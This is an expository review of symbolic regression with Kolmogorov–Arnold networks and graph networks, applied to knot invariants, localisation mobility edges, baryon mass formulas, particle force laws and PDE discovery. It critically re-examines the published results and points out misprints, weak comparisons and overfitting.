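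These results confirm the choice of variables. They also show the limits of an earlier finding by Davies and colleagues, who had noted that the slope captured everything their network had extracted about the signature. That network had 78% accuracy, and later networks extracted a good deal more. The slope's 83.1% in the KAN paper comes from a different test, so the gap between its accuracy and that of the later networks is only approximate, but it is probably too large to be explained by the setup alone. Some of the extra accuracy may correspond to the corrections in the second theorem, but Wolff and colleagues did not turn their networks into formulas, so its source is still unknown. They also did not include an MLP, which would have been a useful check given the history of this dataset.

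### A search without a target

Davies and colleagues had to decide in advance to predict the signature. The 18 invariants can be divided into inputs and outputs in 262,142 ways, which is too many to try, so Liu and colleagues looked for relations among all 18 at once.

They took the real rows of data, each listing the invariants of one knot, and made false rows by shuffling every column separately. A false row contains realistic values, but they come from different knots, so any relation between them is lost. The researchers then trained an [18,1,1] KAN to output 1 for real rows and 0 for false ones. They fixed the last curve as a narrow bell with its peak at zero. To output 1, the network has to make the sum of its first-layer curves close to zero, so for real knots

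$$\sum_{i=1}^{18}g_i(x_i)\approx0.$$

The curves that are not flat show which invariants belong together.

The researchers had first tried this on synthetic data with two separate relations, $x_3=\exp(\sin x_1+x_2^2)$ and $x_5=x_4^3$, plus an unrelated variable $x_6$. The network found the first relation with seed 0 and the second with seed 2024, so a single run can miss a relation that is in the data. On the knots, they trained 200 networks, using 100 seeds at each of two penalty strengths, and the networks fell into three groups.

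One group of variables linked the signature with $\mu_r$ and $\lambda$. This is the relation DeepMind found, but this time nobody had specified the signature as the target. The network did not find the slope formula, because a single sum of one-variable curves cannot represent how $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$ combine in the slope.

Another group of variables consisted of the volume $V$ of the tube around the knot and the two translations, connected by curves that looked like logarithms. Liu and colleagues read this as $V=\mu_r\lambda$ and say that it holds by definition. The printed formula cannot be right, since it would give the knot 12a52 a negative volume. Under the definitions in the mathematicians' paper, the area of the parallelogram is $\lambda\mu_i$ and the volume of the tube is half of that, so $\mu_r$ is presumably a slip for $\mu_i$. The formula also omits the factor of one half, which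 only shifts a logarithmic curve up or down.

The last group linked the injectivity radius with the length of a short closed curve, and mathematicians already knew an inequality between them. The researchers acknowledge that they have "not discovered anything new yet" and hope that deeper KANs will find more, but depth may not be the main obstacle. A relation that holds by definition is exact, so it is one of the easiest ways to tell real rows from shuffled ones. As long as the data contain such relations, runs with many different seeds will probably recover them, and a weak new relation could easily be missed. Removing one variable from each known relation before searching again might help.

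### What the proof adds

A fitted formula is reliable only for knots like those in the data. The formula that uses just $\mu_r$ and $\lambda$ is a good example:

$$\frac{2.94-2.92(0.1\mu_r-1)^2}{0.5+5.36(0.04\lambda-1)^2+0.32(\mu_r-0.18)^2}.$$

The formula gets 77.8% of the test knots right. But its denominator is smallest at $\lambda=25$, and its values shrink again beyond that point. With $\mu_r=1$, raising $\lambda$ from 25 to 50 reduces the result by a factor of more than eight. The same change would double the slope if $\mu_i$ also stayed fixed.

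The slope was only a formula that fit the data well until mathematicians proved a theorem about it, and the first conjecture shows that a claim can hold in millions of examples and still be false. The theorem covers all hyperbolic knots, however large, and limits how far the signature can be from half the slope. The proof also explains the connection. Mathematicians can calculate the signature from any surface that has the knot as its edge. Davies and colleagues use the knot's geometry to construct a fairly simple surface of this kind, whose edge winds around the knot about as many times as the slope indicates.

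The theorem also has consequences outside the original data, for the spaces made by cutting out the tube around a knot and gluing it back in differently. There is one way to do this for every fraction, and nearly all the resulting spaces are hyperbolic. The fractions that give non-hyperbolic spaces are called exceptional. The theorem limits how far an exceptional fraction can be from $-2\sigma$, and the limit depends on the volume and the injectivity radius. For the well-known (−2,3,7) pretzel knot, $-2\sigma$ is 16, and the exceptional fractions that Davies and colleagues list all lie between 16 and 20. They believe that nobody had noticed this pattern before.

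## Localisation boundaries and baryon masses: two known physics formulas

The original KAN paper has two scientific examples, one from knot theory and the other on Anderson localisation in solid-state physics. In a perfect crystal, an electron's wave function spreads through the whole material. In Anderson localisation, disorder confines it to a small region. A material whose electrons are all confined does not conduct. A disordered three-dimensional material can have both extended and localised states, separated by an energy called the mobility edge.

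In one dimension, even slight random disorder localises every state. But a chain of atoms can still have a mobility edge if the disorder is quasiperiodic, meaning it follows a wave whose period never lines up with the spacing of the atoms. Theorists have derived the exact edge for several such chains, so Liu and colleagues could check their own formulas against them.

### Turning wave functions into labels

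The data came from simulated chains. For each state, the researchers calculated the inverse participation ratio (IPR) and from it a number $D$ called the fractal dimension:

$$\text{IPR}=\frac{\sum_n|\psi_n|^4}{\left(\sum_n|\psi_n|^2\right)^2},\qquad D=-\frac{\log\text{IPR}}{\log N}.$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the wave function at atom $n$ and $N$ is the number of atoms. If $N=1{,}000$, a state spread evenly over all the atoms has an IPR of 1/1,000, so $D=1$, while a state on a single atom has an IPR of 1, so $D=0$.

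The KAN predicts whether a state is extended or localised from its energy $E$ and the settings of the simulation. Its last curve is a sigmoid, which turns its input, the sum $g$, into a probability, so the boundary is at $g=0$. Doubling $g$ doesn't move the boundary, so only the ratios between a formula's coefficients matter.

### The Mosaic model: one curve left to learn

In the Mosaic model, a wave-like potential of strength $\lambda$ acts only on every $\kappa$-th atom. The true boundary is $\lambda=|f_\kappa(E)|$, where the function $f_\kappa$ depends on the spacing $\kappa$.

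The hypothetical Alice, now a new PhD student, has a KAN whose inputs are $\lambda$ and $E$. She fixes the last curve as a sigmoid because the task is classification. She needs only $\lambda$ as a function of $E$, so she assumes $g=\lambda-h(E)$ and fixes the curve for $\lambda$ as a straight line. Only the curve $h(E)$ remains to be learned.

Liu and colleagues report that the learned curve matches the true boundary well, but they don't give a formula for it or say how accurate it is. Alice's assumptions are reasonable, and they reduce the problem to fitting one curve in one variable, which a spline can do without the Kolmogorov–Arnold form.

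### The generalised Aubry–André model: rounding to the right answer

The generalised Aubry–André model has the potential

$$V_n=\frac{2\lambda\cos(2\pi nb+\phi)}{1-\alpha\cos(2\pi nb+\phi)},$$

where $b$ is the golden ratio, $\phi$ shifts the wave along the chain and $\alpha$ changes its shape. With energies in suitable units, the true boundary is

$$\alpha E+2\lambda-2=0.$$

Alice uses a [4,2,1,1] KAN with the inputs $\phi$, $\alpha$, $E$ and $\lambda$, and again fixes the last curve as a sigmoid. The trained network is 98.7% accurate. Its plots show that $\phi$ has no effect and that nearly all the other curves are straight lines or parabolas. She restricts the function library to these two shapes, and the software returns

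$$21.06\,\alpha E+45.13\lambda-54.45+1.52E^2+0.66E+3.55\alpha^2+0.91\alpha=0,$$

with an accuracy of 99.0%. The product $\alpha E$ comes from squares of sums, as in the multiplication example.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice could cross out the small terms and round the other coefficients to small integers. Whether this works depends on how she scales the formula. If she divides by 21.06, she gets $\alpha E+2.14\lambda-2.59$, which rounds to $\alpha E+2\lambda-3$. For $\alpha=0$, that puts the boundary at $\lambda=1.5$ instead of 1. If she instead scales the formula so that the coefficient of $\lambda$ is 2, she gets $0.93\,\alpha E+2\lambda-2.41$, which rounds to the true law. Refitting the constants after deleting the terms would be safer, because the deleted squares are never negative and the constant −54.45 probably offsets part of them.

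This is still the best of the three results. Alice correctly inferred from the network that $\phi$ is irrelevant and that lines and parabolas are enough. Liu and colleagues repeat their criticism of symbolic regression here but don't report running a symbolic regression program on these data.

### The modified Aubry–André model: the right function scores worse

In the modified model, electrons can hop between any two atoms, and the parameter $p$ sets how quickly hopping weakens with distance. If hops between neighbours have strength 1, the true boundary is

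$$E+e^p-\lambda\cosh p=0,$$

where $\cosh p=\frac12(e^p+e^{-p})$ is the hyperbolic cosine.

A [4,2,1,1] KAN reached only about 75% accuracy, so Alice moves to a [4,3,1,1] network, which reaches 98.4%. With a large library, the automatic formula is

$$\begin{aligned}&13.99\sin\big(0.28\sin(0.87\lambda+2.22)-0.84\arctan(0.58E-0.26)\\&\quad+0.85\arctan(0.94p+0.13)-8.14\big)-16.74\\&\quad+43.08\exp\big(-0.93\,(0.06(0.13-p)^2-0.27\tanh(0.65E+0.25)\\&\quad+0.63\arctan(0.54\lambda-0.62)+1)^2\big)=0.\end{aligned}$$

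Nobody would recognise the law in this. Alice then simplifies the network by hand, retraining after each replacement.

| Network or formula | What Alice decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spline network, [4,3,1,1] | shape and sigmoid output | 98.4% |
| Automatic formula | large function library | 97.1% |
| Pruned spline network, [4,2,1,1] | to remove a node | 97.7% |
| Partly symbolic network | all curves except those for $p$ are lines or parabolas | 97.7% |
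| Formula with cosh | the curves for $p$ are hyperbolic cosines | 96.9% |
| Formula with parabolas | the curves for $p$ are parabolas instead | 95.4% |
| True law | | 98.6% |

Even the true law misclassifies some states, presumably because those near the boundary are hard to label in a finite chain.

The pruned network has the same shape as the one that failed at 75%, so the failure was in the training and not in the shape. In fact that shape can represent the law exactly:

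$$E+e^p-\lambda\cosh p=\left(E+e^p+\tfrac12\lambda^2+\tfrac12\cosh^2p\right)-\tfrac12(\lambda+\cosh p)^2.$$

But one of the curves for $p$ is then $e^p+\frac12\cosh^2p$, which is not a shifted and stretched copy of any function in an ordinary library.

The hyperbolic cosine is the most questionable of Alice's hypotheses. Liu and colleagues say only that she "may have guessed" it, and it is hard to see how she would without knowing the theory. It also lowers the accuracy from 97.7% to 96.9% (96.6% in their list of formulas), so accuracy gives her no reason to keep it. The formula she gets is

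$$\begin{aligned}&6.92E-6.23(-0.92\lambda-1)^2-12.96\cosh^2(0.53p+0.16)\\&\quad+2572.45\big(-0.05\lambda+0.95\cosh(0.11p+0.4)-1\big)^2+19.89=0.\end{aligned}$$

It contains cosh, but so does the library entry she chose. In the last bracket, training has stretched the function so much that the part in use is close to a parabola. If she picks parabolas from the start, she gets a simpler formula:

$$\begin{aligned}&7.25E-8.81(-0.83\lambda-1)^2-4.08(-p-0.04)^2\\&\quad+12.71\big(-0.71\lambda+(0.3p+1)^2-0.86\big)^2+10.29=0.\end{aligned}$$

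Neither formula agrees numerically with the law as printed. At $p=1$ and $E=0$, the true boundary is at $\lambda=1.76$, but the cosh formula gives about 0.27 and the parabola formula about 0.20. Formulas that far off could hardly be 95% accurate, so Liu and colleagues may have rescaled the variables before training. Anyone using the formulas would need to know that rescaling.

### Eight masses and one formula

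Simulations can supply as many labelled states as a researcher wants, but there are only a few baryon masses to work with. Baryons are particles made of three quarks, such as the proton and the neutron. In the early 1960s, Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman sorted them into groups, including an octet of eight and a decuplet of ten. Within a group, particles that differ only in electric charge have nearly the same mass, so averaging over them leaves four masses in each group.

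Two numbers describe each of these families. The isospin $I$ determines how many particles it has, namely $2I+1$, and the hypercharge $Y$ falls by one with each strange quark. The Gell-Mann–Okubo formula for the mass is

$$M=a+bY+c\left[I(I+1)-\tfrac14Y^2\right],$$

where the octet and the decuplet each have their own constants $a$, $b$ and $c$.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained a [2,3,1] KAN for each group, with $I$ and $Y$ as inputs and the mass as output. The table compares the masses from their formulas with the measured masses and those from the best fit of the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula, all in MeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass).

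| Family | $I$ | $Y$ | Measured | Gell-Mann–Okubo, best fit | KAN formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (proton, neutron) | 1/2 | 1 | 939 | 942.0 | 939.6 |
| Λ | 0 | 0 | 1116 | 1111.5 | 1115.5 |
| Σ | 1 | 0 | 1193 | 1191.5 | 1193.8 |
| Ξ | 1/2 | −1 | 1318 | 1321.0 | 1316.1 |
| Δ | 3/2 | 1 | 1232 | 1235.3 | 1232.1 |
| Σ* | 1 | 0 | 1385 | 1382.1 | 1385.8 |
| Ξ* | 1/2 | −1 | 1533 | 1528.9 | 1532.5 |
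| Ω | 0 | −2 | 1672 | 1675.7 | 1672.2 |

Four points are very few for a neural network. With five intervals per grid, as in the toy example, the nine curves of a [2,3,1] KAN would have 90 adjustable values. He and colleagues therefore copied each mass 1,000 times. They acknowledge that the copies add no physical information but say that they stabilise the search. Because of the copying, the test error cannot measure generalisation, as the training and test sets contain the same four points.

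### The octet: four constants for four masses

For the octet, the software returned

$$355.79(0.39-I)^2+142.62(1-0.66Y)^2+918.76.$$

To bring this closer to the known formula, He and colleagues used the relation $Y^2=4(I-I^2)$, which holds for all four octet families. They obtained

$$M=1115.50-188.26Y+39.14\,I(I+1)-17.03Y^2.$$

They say that this recovers the Gell-Mann–Okubo relation, but the coefficient of $Y^2$ is wrong. It should be minus a quarter of the coefficient of $I(I+1)$, or −9.79.

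That ratio is what gives the law its content. With three constants for four masses, the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula makes one prediction about the octet that the data could contradict:

$$2(M_N+M_\Xi)=3M_\Lambda+M_\Sigma.$$

The measured masses give 4,514 on the left and 4,541 on the right, a difference of 0.6%. If the coefficient of $Y^2$ is free, the formula has four constants and can match any four numbers. As expected, the training loss fell to about $10^{-11}$, and the errors of up to 2 MeV in the table come mostly from rounding the constants.

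Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Discover the Gell-Mann-Okubo formula with machine learning*, had already fitted the same eight masses by symbolic regression. They explain that the extra constant arises because the symmetry behind the octet allows four constants in general. Gell-Mann and Okubo assumed that one particular contribution is zero, which removes a constant and fixes the ratio. Zhang and colleagues' own fit to the octet, with 38.50 for $I(I+1)$ and −16.38 for $Y^2$, doesn't have the right ratio either. They imposed that ratio afterwards so that one formula would cover both groups.

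### What the comparison with PySR missed

He and colleagues also ran PySR on the octet, with $I$ and $Y$ as inputs. It returned

$$M=80.00\,I^2-189.50Y+1111.50,$$

with a typical error of 3.18 MeV, against 1.10 MeV for the KAN formula. They conclude that PySR failed to reproduce the structure of the law. But the relation that they used to rewrite their own formula also gives

$$I(I+1)-\tfrac14Y^2=I^2+I-(I-I^2)=2I^2,$$

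so on the octet PySR's formula is the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula with $c=40$. It has the same constants as their least-squares fit of the law, to within rounding. PySR thus recovered the relation and the KAN did not, although the KAN's extra constant gave it the smaller error.

They also added noise of 5 MeV to the masses and found that the KAN's constants varied less from trial to trial than those from least squares. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because no unbiased method can vary less than least squares for a formula of this kind with random Gaussian noise. Something else must have constrained the KAN's constants, perhaps the penalty or the starting values.

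### The decuplet: the same information twice

In the decuplet, $I=1+Y/2$ for every family, so isospin adds no information once the hypercharge is known. The Gell-Mann–Okubo formula then becomes linear in $Y$, so the masses should be equally spaced. The measured gaps are 153, 148 and 139 MeV.

The KAN formula for the decuplet, once expanded, was

$$M=1358.48-174.21Y-8.67Y^2+6.65I+20.66I^2.$$

Substituting $I=1+Y/2$ turns this into $1385.8-150.2Y-3.5Y^2$, a slightly curved line. He and colleagues instead rewrote it as

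$$M=689.73-672.27Y-90.51Y^2+348.03\,I(I+1).$$

Here the two coefficients have a ratio of −0.26, close to the −0.25 that the law requires. But the ratio depends on how they did the rewriting. Because of the link between $I$ and $Y$, any number $k$ gives a formula with the same four masses:

$$M=(20.66+k)\,I(I+1)-\left(8.67+\tfrac k4\right)Y^2-(181.215+1.5k)Y+1344.47-2k.$$

The ratio is −0.42 with $k=0$ and −0.2503 with $k=10{,}000$. Any sufficiently large $k$ brings it close to −0.25, even for masses that do not obey the law.

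He and colleagues used $k=327.37$ without explaining the choice. This value makes the coefficient of $I(I+1)$ exactly 348.03, the value Zhang and colleagues had published, and the coefficient of $Y^2$ then matches theirs too. That agreement is not independent evidence for either formula, because four decuplet masses cannot determine these coefficients.

A better test is to predict a mass that the network has not seen. Gell-Mann predicted the Ω in 1962, two years before an experiment found it. To test the KAN, He and colleagues left the Ω out and trained on noisy copies of the other three masses. They obtained $M=1383.39-147.62Y$, which gives 1,678.6 MeV for the Ω, within 0.4% of the measured 1,672. They had adjusted the network and its training to suit a straight line, so the experiment tests the equal-spacing rule more than the KAN's ability to find it. An ordinary least-squares line through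 the three measured masses gives 1,684 MeV. The KAN did somewhat better, but a penalty that flattens curves would reduce the slope and could produce the same improvement by accident.

### How much the inputs gave away

The two inputs, $Y$ and isospin, already contain most of the information needed to predict the masses, although He et al. say they imposed no theoretical priors. A linear fit in $Y$ alone explains about 95% of the variance in the octet masses and 99.95% in the decuplet masses. Isospin is needed only to separate the Λ from the Σ and to slightly correct the other octet masses.

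Zhang and colleagues reasonably defend this choice by pointing out that physicists knew about isospin and hypercharge before Gell-Mann and Okubo found the formula, so a program that starts from these numbers has no unfair advantage over the two physicists. But someone still had to work out which particles belong together and which numbers describe them, and neither program was used for that.

Much of the rest came from the form assumed for the formulas. Zhang et al. found that $I$ fits the masses as well as $I(I+1)$ does, and they chose $I(I+1)$ because quantum theory assigns that value to isospin. They also ruled out terms that multiply $I$ by $Y$. He et al. rearranged their formulas towards a known target, a choice they describe as physically motivated. In the octet, each input takes only three values, and either a parabola or a shifted and stretched sine can pass through any three points,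 so the data cannot determine which function belongs on an edge.

In the mobility-edge experiments, the choice of inputs revealed less about the answer. The inputs included $\phi$, which turned out not to matter, and there were enough data for training to show this. He and colleagues could also have added an irrelevant quantity to their inputs, but with four masses the result would mean little, because the network could not distinguish a real cause from a quantity that happened to rise with mass across four families.

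## Force laws extracted from ordinary neural networks

Symbolic distillation, which doesn't need a KAN, works best on ordinary networks made of several small MLPs with separate tasks. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained such networks on simulated particles and recovered the forces between the particles, although the training data contained only accelerations.

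They used graph neural networks, in which each particle is a node and an edge joins every pair of particles. The network predicts an acceleration in three steps:

1. An edge MLP takes the properties of two particles, such as their positions, masses and charges, and computes a list of numbers called a message.
2. The network adds up all the messages that go to the same particle.
3. A node MLP takes this sum and the particle's own properties, and predicts its acceleration.

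The same two MLPs handle every pair and every particle. The layout resembles Newtonian mechanics, where forces add up and the acceleration is the net force divided by the mass. But training only penalises errors in the acceleration, so the messages need not match the forces.

### Why a message has to be a force

Suppose for simplicity that all masses are 1, so the node MLP has to output the net force. Let $f_k$ be the force from neighbour $k$, $e_k$ the message from it, and $\varphi$ the function that the node MLP computes from the summed messages. If the network is perfect for any number of neighbours, it is also perfect for one, so $\varphi(e_k)=f_k$. With several neighbours,

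$$\varphi\Big(\sum_k e_k\Big)=\sum_k f_k=\sum_k\varphi(e_k).$$

A continuous function with this property is linear, so $\varphi(e)=Ae$ for some matrix $A$. If the message has as many components as the force, $A is square, and it is invertible because the network must be able to produce forces in every direction. Therefore $e_k=A^{-1}f_k$, and each component of the message is a fixed linear combination of force components, such as $2f_x-3f_y$.

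When each message has 100 components, $A$ has no inverse, so many different messages produce the same force, and none of them has to resemble that force.

The argument assumes a perfect network and any number of neighbours, but the simulations contained four or eight particles. If every particle always has three neighbours, the edge MLP can add a constant to each message and the node MLP can subtract three times that constant. Cranmer and colleagues allow for such a constant in the formulas they expect to find.

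### From messages to formulas

The team simulated six force laws in two and three dimensions and trained the network in four ways:

- *standard*: messages with 100 components and no constraint;
- *bottleneck*: messages with two or three components, to match the dimensions of the simulation;
- *L1*: 100 components, with a penalty on their absolute size;
- *KL*: 100 random components, with a penalty that pulls each towards pure noise unless the network needs it.

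They then picked the most informative message component and recorded it for 5,000 pairs of particles. They gave these values to Eureqa, along with the masses, the charges, the displacements $\Delta x$, $\Delta y$ and $\Delta z$ and the distance $r$. The displacements and the distance make the search easier, but they also build in the assumption that only relative positions matter.

From the resulting Pareto front, the researchers chose the formula with the largest value of

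$$-\frac{\Delta\log(\text{MAE})}{\Delta c},$$

where MAE is the mean absolute error, $c$ is the formula's complexity and $\Delta$ stands for the change from the next simpler formula. For a force that falls as $1/r$ in two dimensions, the error drops from 2.48 to 0.47 as the complexity rises from 14 to 16. That gives a score of 0.84, the highest in the list, and the formula is

$$\frac{4.59\,m_2\Delta y-15.5\,m_2\Delta x}{r^2}.$$

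This is right, because a force of size $1/r$ along the line between two particles has components proportional to $\Delta x/r^2$ and $\Delta y/r^2$.

An incomplete formula can also score higher than a more accurate one. For the $1/r^2$ force, $-142\,m_2\Delta y/r^3$ leaves out $\Delta x$ and scores 0.44, based on the errors that Cranmer and colleagues report. A formula with both displacements has about a ninth of the error but scores only 0.42.

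The table shows how well a mixture of the true force components fits the messages ($R^2$) and whether symbolic regression recovered the law. The team used PySR for this comparison because they could give every run the same settings.

| Force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016, no | 0.947, yes | 0.004, no | 0.185, no |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013, no | 0.980, yes | 0.002, no | 0.425, no |
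| $1/r$, 2D | 0.000, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.796, yes |
| $1/r$, 3D | 0.000, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.332, yes |
| $1/r^2$, 2D | 0.004, no | 0.993, yes | 0.990, yes | 0.770, no |
| $1/r^2$, 3D | 0.002, no | 0.994, yes | 0.977, yes | 0.214, no |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.883, yes |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036, no | 0.995, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.214, yes |

The force law could be extracted from the bottleneck network in every case, but never from the standard network. For charges in three dimensions, the L1 network predicted accelerations slightly better than the bottleneck network (an error of 0.94 against 0.99), yet its messages had almost no linear relation to the force. So good predictions don't guarantee that a network contains a readable force.

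Some of the successes in the table are less certain than they appear. Three-dimensional springs with the KL penalty are marked as a success, but the paper also lists this case among its failures, with the Eureqa formula $0.57\Delta y+0.32\Delta z$, which omits the dependence on distance.

The table also omits two of the six laws, those for damped springs and for a force that acts only beyond $r=2$. The formula extracted for the second force was $0.15r\Delta y+0.19r\Delta x$ beyond $r=2$. This matches the law in the main text, where the force grows as $r^2$, but not the one in the appendix, where the stated potential $(r-1)^2$ implies components proportional to $\Delta x(1-1/r)$ and $\Delta y(1-1/r)$.

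In a variant of the method, the network predicts the total energy as a sum over particles and pairs. Energy is a single number, so each message has one component and needs no penalty to make it compact. For charged particles, symbolic regression on these messages gave a potential proportional to $q_1q_2/r$, plus terms that do not affect the motion.

### Why splitting the network makes the search feasible

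Cranmer and colleagues also ran Eureqa directly on the raw data from a simulation with six particles. Eureqa had to express the acceleration of one particle in terms of the properties of all six, and the result fit poorly and contained no recognisable physics. The edge MLP's formula uses the properties of only two particles, regardless of how many are in the simulation.

They illustrate the saving with a target that depends on 100 moments in a time series, each with five measurements:

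$$z=f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{100}g(x_j)\Big).$$

A trained network supplies values for $g$ and $f$ separately, so the program can search for one at a time, as with the curves of a KAN. If each function has a billion candidates, the program has to search two sets of a billion instead of one set of $10^{18}$ combinations. Separating the searches also reduces the number of variables from 500 to five in one search and to a single variable in the other.

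The saving depends on choosing the right structure in advance. If the true force law depended on three particles together, a sum over pairs might not be able to represent it, and symbolic regression on the messages could not correct that.

### A formula that beat its own network

The particle laws were already known. For a harder test, Cranmer and colleagues used a simulation of the universe with 215,854 dark-matter halos, the clumps in which galaxies form. The task was to predict the overdensity $\delta_i$ around each halo, which is how far the density there exceeds the average, from the properties of the halo and its neighbours.

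With the L1 penalty, only one of the 100 message components varied noticeably. Symbolic regression on that component and on the node MLP, followed by a refit of the constants to the data, gave

$$\delta_i\approx C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6|r_i-r_j|)^{C_7}},$$

where $M$ is a halo's mass and $r_i$ its position. The average error was 0.0882, against 0.121 for a formula that the researchers had designed by hand. The new formula has seven constants and the older one has three, so part of the gain may come from the extra freedom.

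The fitted exponent $C_7$ is about 20, so a neighbour's weight is almost constant up to a certain distance and then falls very steeply. This looks like a soft version of the hand-designed formula, which adds up only the masses within 20 distance units. This shape may partly reflect how the researchers smoothed the density when they calculated $\delta_i$.

They then repeated the process without the densest 20% of halos, those with $\delta_i>1$, and obtained a formula of the same form.

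| | Error on training halos | Error on the denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula did better than the network on the dense halos because it didn't reproduce the network exactly. Whatever the network had learned beyond the formula improved its predictions within the training range and worsened them outside it. This is good evidence that the formula captures something real in the simulation, but it comes from one dataset, and the researchers don't report how the hand-designed formula did on the same dense halos.

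### Putting the formula back into the network

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents software that automates these steps. The user picks any part of a trained network, and the software records that part's inputs and outputs on sample data, then runs PySR once for each output. The user can then replace the part with a formula from the Pareto front. The formula stays fixed, but it is differentiable, so training can continue to adjust the weights in the rest of the network.

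They first repeated the experiments on forces, with four particles in two dimensions, and this time fitted both message components. The bottleneck network again gave the correct form in all eight cases (two components for each of four laws). The L1 network succeeded in six, and the KL and standard networks in four each. The KL network now recovered $1/r^2$ and failed on $1/r$, the reverse of its earlier results. The standard network was only partly successful on springs, where both message components contained only $\Delta y$ and so still did not capture the full force.

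A new variant starts with 100 components and gradually prunes those that vary least. It also found the correct form in all eight cases, apart from small added constants. Tan and colleagues say the user doesn't need to know the number of dimensions beforehand, but they also write that pruning continues until the messages match the system's dimension. It isn't clear how the software would detect that point.

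The formulas for $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ contain the sending particle's mass, $m_2$, but not the receiving particle's mass, $m_1$. Tan and colleagues explain that the edge MLP can compute either forces, which the node MLP then divides by $m_1$, or accelerations directly. The network predicts equally well either way. A formula without $m_1$ can therefore match the edge MLP and give the correct acceleration, but it would be wrong as a force law.

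A network without this structure may contain no general law to extract. Tan and colleagues cite work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on transformers trained to predict planetary motion. The transformers' predictions were accurate. But symbolic regression on them gave different force laws for different samples instead of Newton's law, so a formula that described such a network well would be wrong about gravity.

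### Solutions and equations of motion

Physics-informed neural networks learn from both data and a differential equation, because training penalises them for violating the equation. Tan and colleagues trained three of these networks on ten data points each, then ran PySR on each whole network.

| System | True solution | Recovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | $e^{-1.974t}\sin(\pi x)$ | $e^{-1.981t}\sin(3.144x)$ |
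| Wave on a string | $\sin(\pi x)\cos(2.105t)$ | $\sin(3.147x)\cos(2.105t)$ |
| Damped oscillator | $1.005\,e^{-2t}\cos(19.90t-0.10)$ | $e^{-2.000t}\cos(19.625t)$ |

These are close matches, but the researchers supplied the physical law, and the formulas describe only its solutions. The researchers also chose to show the formula of complexity 13 for each system, which is the complexity of the true heat and wave solutions by the software's count. An oscillator formula with a phase shift in its cosine would have a complexity of at least 15, so the one shown could not have included a phase shift.

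In the next experiment, the network was not given the equations of motion. The Lorenz system is a set of three equations with chaotic solutions, so tiny differences in the starting point soon lead to very different paths. Tan and colleagues mixed its three variables into ten measurements with a random matrix. Their network compressed the ten measurements to three numbers with a linear layer, used an MLP to predict how fast those numbers change, and expanded the result back to ten. PySR then replaced the MLP with three formulas.

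The mean squared error on test data rose from 8.18 to 15.65. Training the linear layers around the fixed formulas reduced it to 12.66. All three errors are small compared with the variance of 8,631, and the formulas produce a path with the Lorenz shape after a coordinate transformation.

The recovered formulas approximate the dynamics well where the data lie, but they are not an exact recovery of the Lorenz equations. Two of the three contain third-order terms, such as $x_1x_2^2$ with a coefficient of about −0.01. The true equations have no terms above second order, and a linear change of coordinates cannot create any.

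### Noisy measurements on a coarse grid

Many physical laws describe fields such as temperature or velocity, which have a value at every point in space. To find such a law from data, programs usually estimate derivatives from neighbouring measurements, and this magnifies noise. If the points are 1/32 apart, an error of 0.01 in one value changes the estimated slope by 0.32.

*Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) treats grid points as nodes of a graph. Nearby points exchange messages of only one or two components. PySR fits a formula to the messages first, then to the rule that updates each point. Adding up the messages is meant to average out some of the noise, but the method still uses derivatives estimated from the smoothed data as inputs.

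They tested it on a 32 × 32 grid with up to 10% noise. For a wave, at a noise level of 0.2%, the method returned

$$u=\sin(3.1416x)\sin(3.1416y)\cos(3.1416t),$$

which is the exact solution to four decimals. But it doesn't contain the messages at all. PySR had the coordinates and the time among its inputs and found a formula for the field directly, so the result says little about graph networks. Nor is it the wave equation, which also covers every other wave. Without noise, the same method did worse and returned 3.08 and 3.10 in place of π in the sines, so chance in the search evidently matters too.

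The comparison program, PDE-Net 2.0, estimates derivatives with small learned filters. It had lower errors on the wave with no noise and with 0.1% noise, but failed at 0.2%. It didn't find the wave equation either. In this wave, the sum of the second derivatives is always $-2\pi^2u$, so no method could determine from these data whether the acceleration depends on the field's curvature or on its value.

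For a substance that drifts and slowly spreads, the true law and the rule found at 0.5% noise were

$$u_t=-0.18u_x-0.09u_y+0.002(u_{xx}+u_{yy})$$

and

$$u_{\text{new}}=u-0.004\,(u_x+0.51u_y-u),$$

where subscripts such as $x$ and $t$ denote derivatives. The ratio between the two drift terms is almost right. But the spreading is missing, and there is an extra term that makes the substance grow out of nothing. Chen and colleagues criticise PDE-Net for inventing just such a term.

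Chen and colleagues' last test was a decaying vortex in a fluid. The flow keeps its shape and fades by a factor of 0.99005 at each step. The method found 0.99006 at 0.1% noise, but at 10% noise its factor for one of the two velocity components was 0.958. Multiplying by 0.99 describes this vortex but would fail for any flow that changes shape, so they overstate the low-noise result when they present it as evidence that the method captures fundamental laws of conservation and dissipation.

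### Hundreds of inputs

The size of a network matters less for symbolic regression than the number of inputs. Tan and colleagues treated Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion weights, as a function of the numbers in an arithmetic question. For addition, multiplication and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct formula was on the Pareto front. The selection rule preferred longer formulas, which the researchers read as the model's systematic errors. For the product of two three-digit numbers, it chose

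$$x_1\left(x_0+\frac{1}{1.66-31.3\sin x_0}\right).$$

The model's errors are unlikely to follow the sine of a three-digit number, and the formula may just fit scattered mistakes. The printed formula for temperature gives about 32 °F at 30 °C, where the right answer is 86, so it is probably a misprint. The correct formula for counting the 1s in a string of six digits did not appear.

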